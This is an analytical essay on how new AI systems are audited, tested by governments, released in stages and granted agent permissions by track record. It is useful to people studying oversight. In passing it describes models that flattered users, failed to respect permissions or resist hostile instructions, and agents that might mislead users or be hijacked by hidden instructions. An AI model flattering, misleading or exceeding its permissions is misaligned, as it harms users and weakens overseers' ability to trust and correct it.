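Four schemes for assessing AI systems, all published or revised in 2026, base their requirements on capability, possible harm or type of product. None requires broader tests just because a system has no track record.

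*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check the safety claims of leading AI companies. It defines four assurance levels by how much confidence an audit can give. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors mostly assess a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they have more access and also examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider neither the third nor the fourth level feasible yet. They recommend the first level for all models within about a year of the state of the art, and the second for the companies closest to it.

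Under this proposal, a model's age affects when it is reviewed but not its level. A new release would trigger a review, and an audit's conclusions would lapse once their assumptions no longer held. The auditors would also examine how a company makes safety decisions. This changes more slowly than the company's models do, so that part of an audit could still be useful when a new model comes out with no track record.

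The Singapore institute advises testing all relevant topics, kinds of failure and levels of difficulty, and suggests more depth and more unusual cases for systems that could do more harm. Evaluators should list all the categories first and then choose test cases from each. This is sensible for any system but hardest for a new one, because evaluators have to write the list before ordinary users have shown what belongs on it.

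Qi and colleagues also ask the same of new and old systems. Their framework chooses scenarios according to how often they arise in use and how severe a failure would be. The evaluator looks for the set that maximises

α × coverage + β × risk + η × combinations − γ × redundancy,

where the Greek letters stand for the importance of each part. The third term rewards scenarios in which several difficulties occur together, such as a tight budget and a dishonest customer. Such combinations are expensive to cover. One hundred areas make 4,950 pairs, so 30,000 tests would allow about six per pair. The framework draws its scenarios partly from usage logs and incident reports. A new system has neither, which leaves expert judgement, earlier attacks and other systems' records.

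These results are still good evidence for testing broadly, because a narrower set of tests could have missed the model's failures. Before the safeguards, Qwen3-32B passed all 60 scenarios on reliability, resistance to hostile instructions and coping with limited resources, but failed 20 of 22 on respecting permissions and 16 of 18 on fairness, manipulation and privacy.

The same experiment also shows that broad testing can create false confidence. With the safeguards in place, two systems passed all 100 scenarios, which Qi and colleagues call a perfect risk-weighted profile. But a system that passes 100 tests could still have a failure rate of 3%, and one that passes the 14 tests on limited resources could still have a failure rate of 19% in that area. The researchers acknowledge that their numbers are too small for firm conclusions about individual models, and they warn that tests unlike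 real use can mislead. Any claim to have covered "100 areas" needs the same caution. A vendor could turn them into 1,000 by dividing them more finely, without running more tests, and none of them will cover a fault that nobody has thought of. A test report should therefore give the number of tests in each area and name the areas it left out.

RiskRubric goes furthest in treating new and established vendors alike. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, launched it in September 2025 to grade AI models from A to F. Reputation originally made up 5% of the score, so an unknown vendor could lose at most five points out of 100. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, announced that this weight would fall to zero because reputation mixed up the vendor's track record with the model's behaviour. A new category, which covers whether a model stays within its permitted role, gets 16%. The weights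 will vary with the type of product but not with its age.

The revised score also comes with a confidence index, based on how many scanners (automated testing systems run by separate organisations) contributed to it. A new model could then have a high grade and low confidence, which is a fair description of its position. But the number of scanners is a poor measure of coverage. If three scanners all fail to test for flattery, the index will be higher than for one scanner, even though the model may still flatter people. An index based on the number of independent tests in each area would be more informative for a buyer.

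RiskRubric's change is relevant to a common objection, that demanding safety rules favour big companies. A start-up and a large company pay about the same for a broad set of tests, but the large company can spread the cost over millions of customers. A regulator could reduce this advantage by requiring less testing for a product with 500 users than for one with 500 million, unless a single failure could be catastrophic. If the requirements were relaxed as a product built up a track record, testing would also become cheaper for established products. That advantage is smaller than it looks, because a record applies only to one version, so a large company's new model also has to start again.

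### Government testing in the United States

The US government's pre-release tests focus on a few extreme dangers. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a group of federal agencies called TRAINS examines models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed to provide models. The first three agreed to include versions with few or no safeguards, so testers can see what the models can do when largely unrestricted. The programme does not test whether a model flatters its users or gets the dose of a newborn's medicine wrong.

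The programme belongs to a small Commerce Department centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A hospital that hears the government has tested a model therefore has little chance of finding out what the tests covered.

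An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a separate scheme with a 30-day review period (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). A 90-day period appears only in a draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full. It was never in force, although press reports often describe the change as a cut from 90 days to 30. A bill now before Congress would go further than either text.

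| | Unsigned draft, May 2026 | Signed order, June 2026 | American AI Security Act, a bill of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest review | 90 days | 30 days | 30 days, plus a possible 30 |
| When | Before release to other trusted partners | Before release to other trusted partners | Before first release, and again after substantial changes |
| Dangers | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
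| Compulsory | No | No | Yes |

The 30 days are a maximum, and they come before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the public usually has to wait until after that phase. The total delay can therefore be longer than a month.

The main argument against the draft was that it would cause delay. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump refused to sign it on 21 May because he thought it would get in the way of America's lead over China. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some in the industry wanted the 90-day limit on reviews cut to 14 days. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a commentary on the website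 LessWrong, welcomes the move away from 90 days because that is longer than a product cycle. GPT-5.1, for example, was ChatGPT's newest model for about a third of that time.

Fortune also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the draft. Critics who think such rules protect big companies will see this as evidence for their view. But a voluntary review doesn't burden smaller competitors that decline to take part, and companies with the most capable models also have reason to worry about what those models can do.

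The order comes closer than any of the four schemes to requiring more of new systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, says the order is meant only for big jumps in that ability, and CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes him as excluding "incremental version numbers of existing models". The order itself contains no such exemption, and a small update could also cross its capability threshold. Either way, a model with new hacking skills would face deeper tests of those skills but no broader tests of anything else.

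It is harder to tell whether the scheme is voluntary in practice. The order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval. OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). The LessWrong commentary argues that no leading company could safely refuse. That claim has some support, because the White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to offer a limited preview of its Mythos model to another 70 organisations. But outsiders can't examine the terms, because the White House finalised the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later confirmed that the framework was still secret.

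The bill would legally require NSA review, and developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports, however, that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from an endless review, but an overloaded agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. The bill is still in committee.

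### Government testing in Britain and the EU

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, by agreement with their developers. It has no legal power to demand access, and no law sets how long its tests may take.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and the code of practice usually adds outside experts to the evaluation. The European Commission can also evaluate a model to check that the developer has followed the law. The Commission has no fixed review period before release, and developers don't have to wait for its approval.

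## How fast should a new system be released?

Tests miss some faults that appear only in use, so a developer has to decide how many people should use a new system before those faults are known. A wide release provides evidence quickly but exposes many people to the faults. Releasing the system to fewer people limits the harm, but the evidence comes slowly and often from unusual users, such as the developer's own engineers.

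Suppose a new chatbot has a fault that harms the user in one of every 10,000 conversations. One in 20 of those users reports it. The developer needs ten reports to recognise the problem, then three days to investigate and withdraw the model. It takes about 200 failures to produce ten reports, however fast the chatbot is released, but the number of further failures during the three days depends on how many people are using it.

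| Conversations per day | Time until the tenth report | Failures before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 400 days | about 200 |
| 100,000 | 20 days | 230 |
| 1 million | 2 days | 500 |
| 100 million | half an hour | 30,200 |

Going from 5,000 to 100,000 conversations a day reveals the fault more than a year sooner and adds about 30 failures. Going from 1 million to 100 million reveals it only two days sooner and adds nearly 30,000 failures. In this example, a very small pilot is a poor choice, because the fault harms about as many people as in a medium-sized one while everyone else waits for the product. A very large first release is worse, because the developer can't react any faster and many more failures happen in the meantime.

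The example assumes that the first users resemble the later ones. If the fault affects people in emotional distress and the pilot users are programmers, the ten reports may never come. The example also assumes that society can tolerate 200 failures, but even one is too many if the fault could kill thousands of people at once.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Companies often treat a small trial without problems as a reason for a larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much larger the next trial can be. In the process they call confidence bootstrapping, some initial confidence justifies limited use, and if nothing goes wrong, that use justifies more use. They wrote about self-driving vehicles, but the reasoning applies to other new systems.

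Suppose a hospital's AI assistant has a simple filter that blocks any dose above a fixed limit. Before the trial, the hospital is 90% sure that the filter has no fault that could let an overdose through. If the filter has no such fault, it will never fail; otherwise, it fails with some unknown probability q at each use.

A faulty filter gets through n uses without failing with probability (1−q)^n. By Bayes' rule, once n uses have gone well, the probability that the next m will also go well is

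[0.9 + 0.1(1−q)^(n+m)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1−q)^n].

The hospital doesn't know q, so it looks for the value that makes this probability lowest. As in the earlier bound on a new system's risk, the worst value is neither very high nor very low.

To find it for m = n, write x for (1−q)^n, the chance that a faulty filter would have survived the trial. The expression becomes

(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

Setting its derivative to zero gives x² + 18x − 9 = 0, so x is about 0.487 and the probability is 97.4%. The most worrying fault therefore had a 49% chance of causing no failures during the trial. After a trial without failures, the hospital can be about 95% sure that there is no such fault. If there is one, it has a 51% chance of causing a failure in the next n uses. The remaining risk is therefore about 5.1% × 51%, or 2.6%.

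For the next 10n uses, x¹¹ replaces x² and the lowest probability is 92.7%. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Further use, compared with the clean record | Guaranteed chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| One tenth as much | 99.6% |
| The same amount | 97.4% |
| 5 times as much | 94.0% |
| 10 times as much | 92.7% |
| 100 times as much | 90.5% |

Before the trial, the hospital could guarantee only a 90% chance of no failures, however much it used the system. The trial's failure-free record adds a lot of confidence about the near future but almost none about a period a hundred times as long as the trial. The added confidence depends only on the ratio of future uses to past ones, so 1,000 uses without a failure support the next 1,000 as well as a million support the next million.

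The confidence horizon is the amount of further use for which the required confidence still holds. If the hospital requires 95%, its horizon is about three times its record. After 1,000 clean uses it can allow 3,000 more, and if those go well, it has a record of 4,000 and can allow another 12,000. Five such stages take it past a million uses. Each stage can carry a 5% risk of failure, but the total risk over all later stages is at most 10%, because the hospital was 90% sure from the start that no failure would ever happen.

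The horizon depends strongly on the initial confidence. Bishop and colleagues calculate that an assessor who starts only 50% sure, and also requires 95%, gets a horizon of one fifth of the record. The hospital would then need about 38 stages instead of five to reach a million uses. The initial confidence has to come from design, checking and tests, because the system has not yet been used. It is also the only assurance of patients' safety during the first 1,000 uses, so a pharmacist should check every dose in the trial.

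### The aircraft version

Earlier work applied the same reasoning to airliners. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the whole life of an aircraft type, which may mean 100 million to a billion flights, but the manufacturer makes only about 1,000 test flights before approval. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that, on the first day, a regulator needs only enough confidence for perhaps the first six months, when few of the aircraft are in service. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet.

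If the regulator is 99% sure that the software has no dangerous fault, then after 1,000 clean test flights, the chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean is at least 99.3%. Rushby and colleagues claim that this reasoning is the first scientific explanation of why software certification works in aviation. But their paper only proposes experiments to test it, such as asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail, and without such figures the 99% is an assumption.

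### Why growth shortens the horizon

The confidence horizon is a number of uses, so a product reaches it sooner as its use grows. Bishop and colleagues give the example of self-driving vehicles for a controlled site such as a mine. The assessor starts 92% sure that the vehicles have no dangerous fault and requires 95% confidence, so the horizon is five times the record. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, and this record of 120 vehicle-months supports another 600.

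With five vehicles, those 600 vehicle-months would last ten years. They would last only ten months if the operator added ten vehicles every month, and at least 15.4 months if it added three a month for the first year and ten a month after that. The slower start delays the faster rate of growth by a year but gives the operator at least five more months to notice a problem.

When a fleet grows by the same number of vehicles every month, total use grows with the square of time. If the record covers a time t and supports k times as much further use, the horizon h in calendar time satisfies (t+h)² = (k+1)t², which gives

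h = (√(k+1) − 1) × t.

For k = 5, h is 1.45t, so a year of clean use supports nearly a year and a half more.

A popular app can grow much faster than that. If a chatbot's total use doubles every month, it reaches the horizon in log₂(k+1) months, or 2.6 months for k = 5. This figure stays the same as the record grows, so even after two years without a failure, the developer would have only 2.6 months of justified growth ahead. That may be too little if reviewers take a month to check the conversations, because only checked uses count as clean.

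### Where bootstrapping stops working for AI

Few people would claim a 90% chance that a chatbot never makes a serious mistake, but the claim is more plausible for a simple filter around it. Bishop and colleagues make the same distinction for vehicles. A self-driving car in ordinary traffic is too complex for anyone to be confident that it has no faults, but that confidence may be justified for a simple emergency brake in a factory vehicle.

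For the complex case, the claim is a very low failure rate instead of "no fault". Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10% chance of an accident during testing. The driving completed so far then supports three times as much further driving. If one car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third, they complete 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars. This calculation ignores the chance that a car meeting the claimed rate has an accident. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, that is reasonable for about the first 100 vehicle-months, or a million kilometres, over which the chance is at most 1%. Over longer distances, it becomes too large to ignore.

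ChatGPT receives a billion queries a day, or a million about every minute and a half. Even if only one query in 100 million led to a serious failure, there would be about ten a day. The method therefore suits a pilot with a few thousand users. Once a product has a mass audience, some failures are almost certain, so the developer has to estimate how many to expect.

A single failure also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the fault exists. This is reasonable early on: if an acceptable car should have one accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. But a hospital can't use the formula to work out how to regain confidence after a repair.

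Future use must also resemble past use. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and note that a single test car can't sample all the regions where the fleet will drive. Staged releases of AI models often break this condition on purpose. GPT-6 Astra, for example, went to engineers at OpenAI first. A clean record from that stage supports letting similar people use the model for coding, but it hardly helps a developer predict how the model will answer a frightened patient. Where possible, the first stage should go to a random sample of the people who will use the product later.

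Even a representative sample won't help if the developer measures the wrong things. Users in OpenAI's trial of the April 2025 update seemed to like the model, so the trial supported a wider release. A formula for the confidence horizon would have made matters worse, because it would have given a precise figure for how far to expand the release when nobody was measuring the model's main fault.

### Waiting for evidence

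A developer can use bootstrapping to work out how much use a clean record supports, but not whether the benefits of that use justify the risk. Economists have tried to answer the second question, and their recommendations differ mainly because they make different assumptions about where the evidence comes from and whether society can reverse a release.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence comes with time. In their model, a new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it may lead to a disaster. The disaster would damage every sector using the technology, and some would be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year until it happens, so each year without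 one makes it less likely that one is coming at all.

A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss:

extra output per year > μ × λ × η × L.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, η is the probability that the sector couldn't switch back, and L is the total value the sector would then lose.

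In an invented example, a school system's old methods are worth 100 a year. Teaching with AI is worth 120 a year, growing by 2% a year, but if it turns out to be harmful, it does 240 of damage a year, growing at the same rate. The authorities discount the future at 5% a year. L is then 6,000, the sum of the lost value of the old methods (100/0.05 = 2,000) and the net damage ((240 − 120)/0.03 = 4,000). With a 20% probability of disaster, an arrival rate of 20% a year and a 50% chance of being unable to go back, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 6,000, or 120 a year. The gain from teaching with AI is only 20 a year, so the schools should wait.

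After seven years without a disaster, μ has fallen from 20% to about 5.8%. The gain has grown to 38 a year and roughly equals the expected loss, so the schools can start. If AI teaching improved by 4% a year instead of 2%, they should wait about nine years. One of Acemoglu and Lensman's more surprising results is that faster progress can justify a longer wait. It increases the possible damage, and it means a short delay gives up less relative to the benefits that will come later if all goes well.

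When a technology can be used in many sectors, the best plan is to start where it could do the least damage and expand slowly at first. Companies will expand too fast if they bear only part of the harm. They may also start in the wrong sectors. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy. If regulators can't set a separate tax for each sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

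The school example is weak in assuming that the authorities can learn about the technology for seven years while no school uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is true of some faults, such as calculator hacking, which simulations might have revealed before release. But if nobody had thought to measure flattery, waiting another year would probably not have revealed it.

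### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of society that uses it, from zero with no users to certainty with a release to everyone.

To see what follows, suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, a regulator should release it only if the probability μ of harm is below 25%. With learning, and if she can withdraw it, a full release is worth

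1 − 4μ + 0.9 × (1−μ).

The last term is the benefit in the second period, when she keeps the technology only if it has proved harmless. The total is positive when μ is below about 39%. Below that level, she should release the technology even if she expects it to do net harm in the first period, because the value of the information outweighs that harm.

If she can't withdraw it, a larger first release still reveals more, but it leaves more people stuck with a harmful technology. The best first release is then often partial:

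| Probability that the technology is harmful | Best first release if it can be withdrawn | Best first release if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | everyone | everyone |
| 20% | everyone | 69% |
| 27% | everyone | 45% |
| 35% | everyone | nobody |
| 45% | nobody | nobody |

(These figures come from the model's payoff equations. The January 2024 manuscript's own formula for the case with withdrawal has a sign error, which would allow a full release at up to 61%.)

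In the 27% row, the regulator would keep the technology off the market if she could learn nothing from its use. Because use produces evidence, she should release it to nearly half of society, even though she can never take it back from them.

The case for "everyone" depends on the assumption that a release to half the public is only half as informative as a full one. That seems wrong for most faults in a popular product. In the chatbot example at the start, a release at one hundredth of full scale revealed the fault within two days. The assumption is more plausible for harms that appear only once a technology is everywhere, as might happen with political misinformation or job losses.

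Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow the first users to provide more information than later ones. In their model, a test with m users produces useful information with probability

(m/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users that would make this certain and α is less than 1. If κ is a million and α is one half, 10,000 users give a 10% chance and 250,000 give a 50% chance. Twenty-five times as many users therefore make the test only five times as likely to succeed, which favours a limited test over a full release when the risk is uncertain.

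The best size of the test depends on the ratio of the value of the information to the expected harm per tester. With α at one half, halving this ratio cuts the best size to a quarter. A developer will overestimate the ratio if it is too optimistic about the risks or ignores harm to people who don't use the product. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the developer would then make the test too large. If it is optimistic enough, it may skip the test and release to everyone.

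One proposal would let a regulator choose between immediate release and a test with a maximum number of users, then approve or withdraw the system after the test. A tax on harm would work if everyone agreed about the risks, but it hardly deters an optimistic developer, who expects to pay little. Adjusting the tax for the developer's beliefs would solve this problem only if the regulator could observe those beliefs. If the regulator had to ask, the developer could pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

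The main model assumes that the developer can reverse the release. If the release can't be reversed, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend permitting a product if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and banning it otherwise, with no test. This contradicts the 27% row above, where a partial release is best, because they represent irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so information has no value. In Gans's model, a regulator who can't take the technology away from its first users can still withhold it from everyone else, which seems closer to how AI spreads.

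### A speed limit that responds to evidence

Developers learn about a new system both by expanding its use and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both ways of learning. At each date, a company decides how far to expand a technology, and it can never reduce the scale later. Some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, and new evidence can change how people interpret what they saw earlier.

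The regulator must also allow for the possibility that the company knows more than she does, and that it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than the rest of society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that she can get the best guaranteed result with an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on scale that depends at each date on the evidence so far. To set the cap, she works out how fast she would expand the technology herself, given what she knows, and forbids the company to go faster.

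Suppose the regulator caps a new system at 10,000 users in the first month and, if no serious harm has appeared, at 100,000 in the second, but the company stops at 4,000. The regulator needn't force it to go on if the company is more willing to take risks than society. Such a company will hold back only if it has bad news or expects to learn something worth waiting for, and in either case society has at least as much reason to wait. This argument fails if the company is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits. It might then hold back a useful product, and a cap can't make it go faster.

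Other policies can give an equally good guarantee, but the regulator would later have reason to change them. She would have no reason to change the adaptive cap, so companies can expect her to keep to it. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a slow expansion can allow time to reduce the danger, for instance through new laws or safety research.

| Model | How society learns | Can it go back? | Recommendation |
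|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Not in every sector | Start with the least dangerous sectors and expand slowly |
| Gans | Through use | Considers both cases | Release to everyone if the risk is acceptable; often only partly if there is no way back |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Through use, with diminishing returns | Yes, in the main model | Limited test, then approval or withdrawal |
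| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both | No | A cap that depends on the evidence |

The right speed depends on how quickly people discover AI faults, which none of these papers estimates. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the cap should be, who should set it or how to enforce it, but their result is a useful standard for judging actual rules. For example, the voluntary American review can delay the initial release but doesn't limit how quickly the release grows afterwards. An adaptive cap would still apply after the review and could stay in place while the evidence was poor.

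### Limited releases in practice

Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their paper, people often thought it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, which gave a restricted group access to the Claude Mythos model. They describe it as a way to gather information about possible risks before a wider release, as in their paper's model.

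The resemblance is only partial. In their model, a regulator sets the size of the test and uses its results to decide on the next step, whereas Anthropic itself chose to restrict Mythos. The White House opposed a wider preview, but no law gave the government formal power to decide at that stage. A company that restricts its own release can end the restriction when a competitor catches up, whatever the test has found. Such a release would be useful to outsiders only if the company published how much the first group used the model, what counted as a failure and what result would permit the next stage.

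A trial with trusted organisations can show whether a model damages files or misleads its users, but it provides little evidence about misuse, because the developer chose people who were unlikely to try it. A thousand weeks without an incident at banks and software companies don't support a confidence horizon for a public that includes criminals. Before each expansion, the developer needs testers who attack the model.

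### Finding faults sooner or avoiding permanent harm

The argument for releasing a system quickly is that some faults appear only when ordinary people use it. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who takes the risks seriously but believes that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises Gans's argument that, if only real use can reveal the harms, delay postpones the benefits without making anyone safer, and faster adoption reveals the harms sooner. The flattering GPT-4o update supports this view up to a point. Within a weekend, users exposed the flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company could restore the old version. But a release to 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would still have reached 5 million people, which would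 very likely have been enough to expose the flattery if OpenAI had asked them the right questions.

The opposing case is that withdrawing a product doesn't always reverse its effects. OpenAI could replace the update, but it couldn't undo a decision someone had made on the model's advice. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, withdrawing it won't recover the stolen records. A developer that lets people download a model can't withdraw it at all, as the spread of deepfake software has shown.

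The economists disagree less than one would expect from their models. In a 2024 newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans accepts that AI will probably have consequences that are hard to reverse. He recommends more small experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than a pause in development. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who favour a speed limit, think with hindsight that the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, because the more powerful systems released since then have not caused significant harm and have taught society a great deal. They add that it may still be too early for any limit.

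That judgement relies on a fairly clean record, which the bootstrapping table shows is weak evidence about much heavier use. It is even weaker evidence about models that can do things their predecessors couldn't. For faults like flattery, where each case does limited harm and the developer can restore an older version, a quick release to a few per cent of users seems better than a long delay. If the risk is that the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, even one failure may be unacceptable, so the developer should learn as much as it can from tests before anyone outside gets access. If it plans to let people download the model, it should first run the limited release stages on its own servers, where it can still switch the model off.

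## How should an agent's permissions grow with its record?

A hospital that uses an AI agent, a system that can act through software tools as well as answer questions, has to decide what the agent may do without asking. The usual approach is to put the agent on probation and expand its permissions gradually. In the first week, it might only read the appointment book. If that goes well, it could be allowed to move appointments and later to send routine letters, while a doctor still signs every prescription. The agent loses permissions if it makes serious mistakes or goes unused for a long time.

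Employers have long treated new staff this way. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies the methods of personnel security to AI. It compares a model card, the developer's summary of a model's purpose and test results, to a job applicant's CV. But most known human insiders who harmed their organisation turned against it only after joining, so an employer has to keep watching after the initial checks. Martin and Mercer also warn of "privilege creep", in which people keep their old access when they change jobs. An agent that can issue refunds while working for the accounts department should lose that permission when it moves to other work.

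### Turning a record into a score

The simplest score is the share of tasks the agent completed correctly. An agent that succeeded in 9 of 10 tasks gets the same 90% as one that succeeded in 90 of 100, although the hospital knows much more about the second.

The Beta distribution shows the difference. Jøsang and Ismail used it for reputation scores in 2002, and recent work on AI agents, such as *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), still cites them. Let x be the probability that the agent completes a task correctly. Starting from a uniform prior, the hospital weights each value of x, after s successes and f failures, in proportion to

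x^s × (1−x)^f.

This gives a Beta distribution with parameters s+1 and f+1, whose average is (s+1)/(s+f+2). The hospital can also calculate a lower bound, the value that x exceeds with 95% probability. For n successes and no failures, the bound is 0.05^(1/(n+1)).

| Record | Share correct | Average of the Beta distribution | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tasks yet | none | 50% | 5% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 83% | 64% |
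| 10 of 10 | 100% | 92% | 76% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 89% | 84% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 88% |

Ranking the agents by their average would put the one with 10 perfect tasks above the one with 90 successes in 100, but ranking them by the lower bound reverses that order. If the hospital requires a lower bound of 80% before it lets an agent move appointments, only the last two agents qualify.

The hospital needs a separate score for each serious kind of failure, with a much stricter requirement for overdoses than for misspelt names.

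The hospital also has to decide how long old successes should count. Lygizou and Kalles describe two common methods, a sliding window that keeps only the latest tasks and a forgetting factor that reduces the weight of older ones. Both help the hospital notice a decline, but they limit how certain it can become. If every new task cuts the weight of all earlier ones by 2%, even an endless record counts as only 50 tasks. The lower bound could then never rise above about 94%, however well the agent performed.

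### The Progressive Trust draft

Sato (2026) makes a detailed proposal for probation in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*. Sato submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is a draft, not an adopted standard, and the version of 5 September 2026 expires in March 2027.

Each agent gets five scores between 0 and 1, and the recommended starting value for each is 0.5.

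| Score | What it measures | Weight in the overall score | Half-life without new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches the control system's decisions | 30% | 60 days |
| Judgment | Whether it asks for human help at the right moments | 25% | 45 days |
| Effectiveness | How often it reaches its goal | 20% | 30 days |
| Precision | How rarely it has to undo its own actions | 15% | 30 days |
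| Adaptability | Whether it adjusts after the control system refuses an action | 10% | 45 days |

The control system recommends wider authority for an agent only if all five scores reach their thresholds, each covers at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and no strongly negative event has occurred in the past 30 days. A person must approve every increase.

In Sato's worked example, a travel-booking agent has reached its goal in 26 of 30 sessions. The system recommends raising its authority from level 2 to level 3, the highest, and a person agrees. The effectiveness score is 0.87, but 26 successes in 30 give a Beta lower bound of 73%. The judgment score of 0.88 is based on three requests for human help, and even three good outcomes out of three would give a lower bound of 47%. The minimum of 20 sessions therefore doesn't ensure enough evidence for each score.

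The self-assessment score has a different weakness. It rises when the agent is confident and the control system permits the action, whether or not the action is right. A hospital agent that confidently recommended the wrong dose would still raise its score if the dose was within the permitted range.

An operator can automate reductions in an agent's permissions only at the lowest level of urgency, "advisory". More urgent reductions, including those that follow a strongly negative event, need a person's approval, which slows them down. A hospital would probably want the agent to lose its access to prescriptions at once, and a person to decide later whether to restore it.

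During long disuse, a high score moves back towards 0.5, and the gap must at least halve in each half-life. In the example, the judgment score falls from 0.88 to 0.69 after 45 idle days, but the agent keeps its level 3 authority because no score has crossed the threshold for a reduction. The case for decay is also weaker for software than for people, because an unchanged model doesn't get worse while it is switched off, whereas a surgeon loses skill after months away. The hospital's drug list and computer systems may have changed in the meantime, but a review after each change would deal with that more directly than lowering the score according to the number of idle days.

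### Amazon's graduated autonomy

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a design that relies less on human approval. Every new agent starts on probation "regardless of test performance". The system then scores the agent's latest 50 actions from 0 to 100. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%.

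| Tier | Score range | Score needed for promotion into it | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Can also write; a person approves high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Can execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Full access; audit only afterwards |

The score must stay above the promotion threshold for the whole 50-action window. The extra five points stop an agent near a boundary from moving repeatedly between tiers. The system demotes an agent immediately if its safety score drops below a separate minimum, or if it detects an attempt to hijack the agent with hidden instructions. A policy outside the agent's program enforces the tiers, so they don't depend on the agent obeying them.

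The separate minimum for safety is a good idea, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Accuracy has no such minimum. If accuracy is the percentage of tasks done correctly, an agent with perfect marks elsewhere could get 8 of its 50 tasks wrong and still score 96, enough for full access. It could get 48 wrong and still enter the "trusted" tier. An agent that bad would almost certainly lose points for efficiency or compliance too, but a hospital should still set a minimum for accuracy.

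An agent with a perfect record in either design could still have a substantial failure rate, according to the rule of three and, for the shortest record, the exact formula that the rule approximates.

| Clean record | Failure rate still possible | Failures at that rate in the next 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sessions, the Progressive Trust minimum | 14% | 140 |
| 50 actions, the AWS window | 6% | 60 |
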